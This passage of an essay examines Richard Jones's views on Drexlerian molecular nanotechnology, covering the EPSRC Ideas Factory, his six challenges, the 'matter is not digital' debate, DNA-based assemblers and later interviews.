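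The results are still the kind of evidence the 2004 dispute lacked, because they show mechanosynthesis happening repeatedly at chosen sites, with a measured failure rate. A group starting on a matter compiler today would have some real operations to put in its list, but they handle one kind of carbon fragment on one material, and 18 atoms is far from a macroscopic product. The Canadian government funded the research, and the Canadian Bank Note Company also funded the work on hydrogen-capped silicon. Neither paper mentions the Ideas Factory.

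The DNA route has the opposite strengths. A tenth of a millilitre of the 2016 peptide mixture would hold about 6 × 10^14 cargo strands, all growing at once, but the chains are short and many have blocks missing. Recent work has concentrated on the mechanism. *Information propagation through enzyme-free catalytic templating of DNA dimerization*, for example, describes a DNA template that selects one of nine possible pairs of components and can be reused, unlike the instructions in the 2016 machine. But the pairs are made of DNA and held together by base pairing, so this is not yet a way to make other molecules.

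Turberfield is still working on the assembler. In *Mechanism for a molecular assembler of sequence-controlled polymers using parallel DNA* (2025), Bath and Turberfield point out two faults in the 2016 design: new blocks join at the far end of the chain, and nothing checks that one reaction has finished before the next begins. Their new design returns to a single instruction tape. Blocking strands cover the later instructions, and the growing chain moves from its old adapter onto each new block, as in a ribosome. When the chain leaves, it frees the end of the old adapter. A DNA-copying enzyme can then start from that end and push the next blocking strand off the tape as it works. If the reaction fails, the end stays covered and the machine stops instead of skipping a block.

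Bath and Turberfield tested most of the parts with experiments and simulations. The enzyme removed half of the blocking strands in under 20 minutes after they lengthened a binding site that was too short. A different UKRI grant funded this work. They also have preliminary evidence that they can attach building blocks to the adapters and that the enzyme can use an adapter once its block has come off. They have not yet shown a growing chain passing from one adapter to the next, the step that makes the product.

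## What does the Ideas Factory show about Jones's view of radical nanotechnology?

Jones had chosen the biological route over Drexler's long before the sandpit met. In a 2004 article for Physics World, he called Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results" and argued that engineers should borrow the soft materials and methods of cells instead. He had no doubt that radical nanotechnology, his term for working machines on the scale of single molecules, was possible, since cells already contain it.

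He also took *Nanosystems* seriously. In *If biology is so smart*, Jones recalled comparing it to *The Lord of the Rings*, a long, dense book that half the world loves and the other half thinks is rubbish. His own verdict, on Soft Machines, was somewhere in between. He thought Drexler had written carefully, made no obvious fatal error and broken no obvious physical law. But later research had made some of Drexler's estimates out of date, and many vital components were still "black boxes" that had a function but no detailed design. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was then saying that somebody might plausibly build a fabricator within a decade. Jones found this highly implausible even if all the science were already settled, and more than two decades later nobody has built one.

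### Why rigid machines would struggle

Jones's main objection is that physics looks very different at small sizes. His example was the tiny submarine that illustrators often show in the bloodstream. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity. It is ρvL/η, where ρ is the fluid's density, v the speed, L the size of the object and η the viscosity. For a naval submarine it is around a billion. For a submarine 100 nanometres long, moving at a tenth of a millimetre a second, it is about 0.00001, so the submarine would stop almost as soon as its engine did. Water molecules would also jostle it constantly (Brownian motion), and its moving parts would bend. Surface forces are so strong at this scale that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

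Cells make use of Brownian motion, which carries molecules to where they react, and surface forces, which help components assemble themselves. Jones concluded that evolution had optimised life for the nanoscale, so engineers would do better to copy cells' methods than to build a miniature factory.

Drexler objected that Jones had not proved this, since natural selection has never acted on molecular machinery that works without water. Jones replied that a design can be optimal only for a particular environment. He "wouldn't exclude the possibility" that MNT would work at 3 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum. He was more interested in what works at ordinary temperatures, mainly because he expected medicine to be an important use.

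That concession looks more important now, because in 2026 CBN Nano Technologies placed carbon atoms on silicon at 4 kelvin, close to the conditions Jones had left open. The experiments are a serious problem for anyone who thought mechanosynthesis impossible, but Jones never did, and they are weak evidence about machines that have to work in warm water.

### The six challenges

In late 2005, Jones, in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, tried to move the argument on by giving Drexler's supporters a list of research problems:

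1. **Stability.** Drexler's gears and cogs have strained bonds and a lot of surface, and surfaces tend to rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters, for example, acquire a graphite-like coat. Jones wanted quantum-chemistry calculations of whether the parts would keep their shape.
2. **Thermal noise.** Drexler had calculated how much the tip of one positioning arm would wobble. Jones wanted simulations of more complex machines in which the mountings shook as well.
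3. **Friction.** Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction produces heat, which would make the parts less stable. He wanted simulations of simple machines being driven.
4. **A motor.** Drexler's electrostatic motor works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, but he had given only an outline. Electrons have to jump across small gaps, and the current depends so steeply on the width of the gap that thermal noise could be a serious problem. Jones wanted a design specifying every atom.
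5. **A clean interior.** Stray molecules would damage the machinery, so it needs a sealed vacuum, but it also has to take in raw materials and deliver products. Jones wanted a design for a rigid valve or pump that would admit a chosen molecule and keep out oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency".
6. **A route.** Supporters should either work with microscopists on mechanosynthesis or explain how soft, wet machinery could be used to build hard, dry machinery.

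A rough calculation shows why thermal noise is a problem. A part on a mounting of stiffness κ wobbles by about √(k_BT/κ), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a wobble of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. If a hundred such parts are stacked, the last one wobbles ten times as much, which is more than a bond length. Designers can reduce the wobble by using stiffer parts or by cooling the machine, and cooling it to 4 kelvin would reduce the wobble nearly ninefold.

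Some replies to Jones's post made good points. The fifth challenge was unfair as worded, since Jones himself told one reader that the laws of thermodynamics forbid perfect separation by osmosis. The minimum energy needed to remove a molecule of a contaminant rises with the logarithm of the purity, so each tenfold improvement takes the same modest amount of extra energy, but perfect purity would take infinite energy. A reader called Jim suggested a "6 sigma" standard instead, which in industry means a few failures per million. In a reply posted by another reader, Michael Vassar pointed out that a machine might not need Drexler's motor if pistons could carry force in from outside.

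Brian Wang, an enthusiast, was less convincing on the first challenge. He cited new work by Freitas and others, who had used over 10,000 hours of computing time to simulate placing carbon pairs on diamond. When this did not satisfy Jones, Wang accused him of changing his criteria. But Jones had asked from the start whether the finished parts would be stable, which a simulation of adding a few atoms cannot show.

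A reader called Hal, who was undecided about MNT, thought Jones sometimes went too far in the other direction. Unsolved problems do not show that a scheme will probably fail. Jones accepted that he had no proof, but said MNT became less likely to work the longer its supporters went without significant progress. That reasoning is sound provided people are trying, and in 2005 hardly anyone was. CBN has since tried, and has achieved what the experimental half of the sixth challenge required, but not the gears, the motor or the valve.

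### Is matter digital?

Earlier in 2005, Jones had made an argument that seems awkward for someone about to direct a programme on the software control of matter. Drexler had compared general-purpose manufacturing with general-purpose computing. Jones answered on Soft Machines that "matter is not digital." One computer can handle spreadsheets, music and films, he argued, because all of them reduce to ones and zeros. A general-purpose factory would need an equally simple code for all material things. To keep the code simple, its designers would have to limit themselves to very few operations, preferably one, and so would end up with very few materials. Diamond is strong but poorly suited to solar cells and perhaps to use inside the body.

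Peterson replied in *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* that digital means discrete, not binary, and that atoms are discrete enough for engineering. Chris Phoenix added that when two atoms come close enough to bond, they "snap" into position, which corrects small errors in placement. He therefore compared bonds to transistors, which engineers can combine without worrying about the exact voltage in each one.

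Jones thought the analogy failed because bonds, unlike the transistors in a processor, are not all the same. A bond at the edge of a surface behaves differently from one in the middle, even when every atom is carbon. A step that works in one place may fail in another, so the simple code becomes a "rapidly proliferating babel of different operations", each of which needs separate work.

The 2026 experiments support him on this. The same CBN tool was much less reliable on bare silicon than on hydrogen-capped silicon, which has different bonds.

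Phoenix had a fallback argument that these results do not affect. He expected an efficient system to make only a few materials, but thought it could vary their structure to get a wide range of properties. A lattice of tiny struts, for instance, could be stiff or springy depending on its design. Jones agreed in principle, but said this would mainly produce better structural materials. He added that people still build with wood and brick because they are cheap and good enough. He saw no easy way for Phoenix's few designs to recognise a particular protein or control light. Peterson, in *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues*, accepted that builders would be very constrained at first.

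Directing the Ideas Factory would contradict Jones's view of radical nanotechnology only if software control had to work the way Phoenix described. In the 2016 DNA machine, the sequences digitally determine only the order of the building blocks. The bonding happens separately, between whatever blocks the chemists have attached, so one system could make two kinds of bond. Chemists still have to find reactions that work alongside DNA, so the machine falls well short of building from an arbitrary blueprint, but it doesn't have to build everything from one material.

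Jones found this kind of programming interesting for its own sake. In a later Soft Machines post, *On Descartes and nanobots*, Jones wrote that a DNA robot's program is implicit in how the robot is built and how it interacts with its surroundings, rather than loaded into it. The call had described the DNA route in almost the same terms.

### Was directing the event constructive?

Jones had some claim to be helping Drexler's cause before the call came out. In 2006 Wang accused him of trying to cut off funding for MNT. Jones answered that Moriarty had just won about $1.7 million of government money for an ideas factory called "Matter compilation via molecular manufacturing", and that he had supported the proposal. "Molecular manufacturing" is what Drexler's supporters call MNT, so the debt to Drexler is clearer in this title than in the published call. Jones had also made sure that the phrase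 appeared as a sub-heading in the classification used by Britain's nanotechnology programme. He said that he and Moriarty were "pretty much the most pro-Drexler mainstream scientists currently around", because they took the ideas seriously enough to criticise them.

He made that assessment of himself while he was under attack, but his conduct fits it. He gave up the chance of a grant so that he could direct the event, asked Drexler's supporters for ideas, and said afterwards that the results deserved more money. The amount of funding was also close to what he had recommended. He wrote under the six challenges that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for MNT, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

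Jones's role as director of the Ideas Factory is only limited evidence of his view of radical nanotechnology. Moriarty proposed the topic and EPSRC set the terms. The call was for a "device or scheme", which left room for the soft route that Jones already preferred, so he could direct the Ideas Factory without conceding anything to Drexler. He also explained in Soft Machines that he expected a matter compiler to be most useful for making things that manipulate light and electrons, not Drexler's mechanical devices. None of the three projects was designed to test Drexler's gears, bearings or motor.

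"Constructive" is still a fair description, as long as it means Jones wanted experiments to settle the argument. He had taken this view of the earlier dispute over Freitas's plans for diamond, when he wrote that Freitas and Ralph Merkle had made "a very positive step" by going into experimental detail, and that criticism of this kind "isn't destructive" but part of how science advances.

In 2008 EPSRC awarded Moriarty £1.53 million over five years for the experiments, which would test whether a probe could build diamond atom by atom. The grant was slightly more than EPSRC had first set aside for all three sandpit projects. Moriarty called the project "Digital Matter?" Freitas and Merkle, whose predictions he was going to test, were partners. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008), which they had founded, announced that the work would provide the proof-of-principle experiments Jones had asked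 for. Jones was EPSRC's strategic adviser on nanotechnology at the time, according to Danaylov (2016), in *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, but there is no evidence that he was involved in the award. The award does show that the council was willing to fund the hard route on its own.

### What he said later

Jones became less patient with Drexler's supporters, though not with the science. In a comment reproduced in *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he described their views as a "belief package" that also included radical life extension, superhuman artificial intelligence and a "singularity". He had come to think that the technical questions he was qualified to discuss were not really the main issue.

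In an interview with the transhumanist magazine *H+*, Jones was warmer about Drexler himself. "I'm both a fan of Eric Drexler and a critic," he said, before correcting this to "a critic of many of his fans". Asked how much progress they had made on his six challenges, he answered, "Not a great deal, as far as I can tell." He said new simulation software had helped with the first three, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008. He did not mention the Ideas Factory or Moriarty's grant, although the sixth challenge had called for microscopists to work on mechanosynthesis. James Lewis, who quoted the interview at length in a Foresight Institute post, conceded that nobody had published a detailed path from soft machines to nanofactories.

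Jones went into more detail with Open Philanthropy, which was investigating whether nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe. According to GiveWell's summary of his main points, *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he agreed with Drexler that soft approaches were the better place to start. He disagreed with Drexler about the next step, because he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

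Jones named DNA nanotechnology as a promising area to fund and Turberfield as one of its leading researchers. He thought that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably produce progress. The total, about £100 million, would be forty times the reported funding for the three sandpit projects. With that money he would first hire Ramin Golestanian, an Oxford theorist of molecular machines, then chemists to look for an artificial fuel, and specialists in chemical computing such as Turberfield. He would also consider making something like artificial bacteria, which he admitted would resemble "grey goo", the runaway self-copying machines that Drexler had warned about in *Engines of Creation*.

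Jones blamed slow progress on the difficulty of the science and did not think opponents had deprived the field of money. As evidence, he estimated that around £1 billion had gone into scanning tunnelling microscopy. Most users of these microscopes were not trying to build anything with them, which weakens this evidence. He had made a better argument under the six challenges, where he compared MNT with DNA nanotechnology. Researchers in that field also complained about funding, but several hundred scientists had joined it anyway. He had just sifted through more than 500 papers that cited a single important one from 1998, while MNT had only a handful of papers. Wang replied that working on MNT was a risky career choice and that DNA researchers had inherited tools from the human genome project. Both points are plausible, but they could be true even if nobody had suppressed MNT.

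Jones was not particularly worried about weapons either. He expected cheap armed robots to become a threat much sooner, and saw many unknown steps between current technology and a self-copying nanofactory. He also doubted that nanofactories could produce weapons cheaply, because the price would have to cover development as well as materials. The last argument is the weakest, because development costs affect what a seller charges, but a government or thief with a working nanofactory could still make as many weapons as the raw materials allowed.

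His short book *Against Transhumanism* (2016) made these arguments part of a wider case against the singularity. In an interview about the book, Jones and Danaylov discussed Drexler's vision as "reducing the material world to software", the idea Jones had rejected in 2005. If matter cannot be programmed so easily, even a very intelligent machine would have to do slow, difficult experiments before it could remake the physical world.

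The statistician Cosma Shalizi recommended the 2005 critique in July 2026 in his online notebook on nanotechnology. He had found *Engines of Creation* convincing around 1990 but had changed his mind by 2004. Like Jones, he expects powerful molecular technologies to resemble "biology more than clockwork". But he also thinks that without Drexler's mechanical vision, real nanotechnology would have arrived later or not at all, which is close to the claim Moriarty had rejected on Soft Machines.
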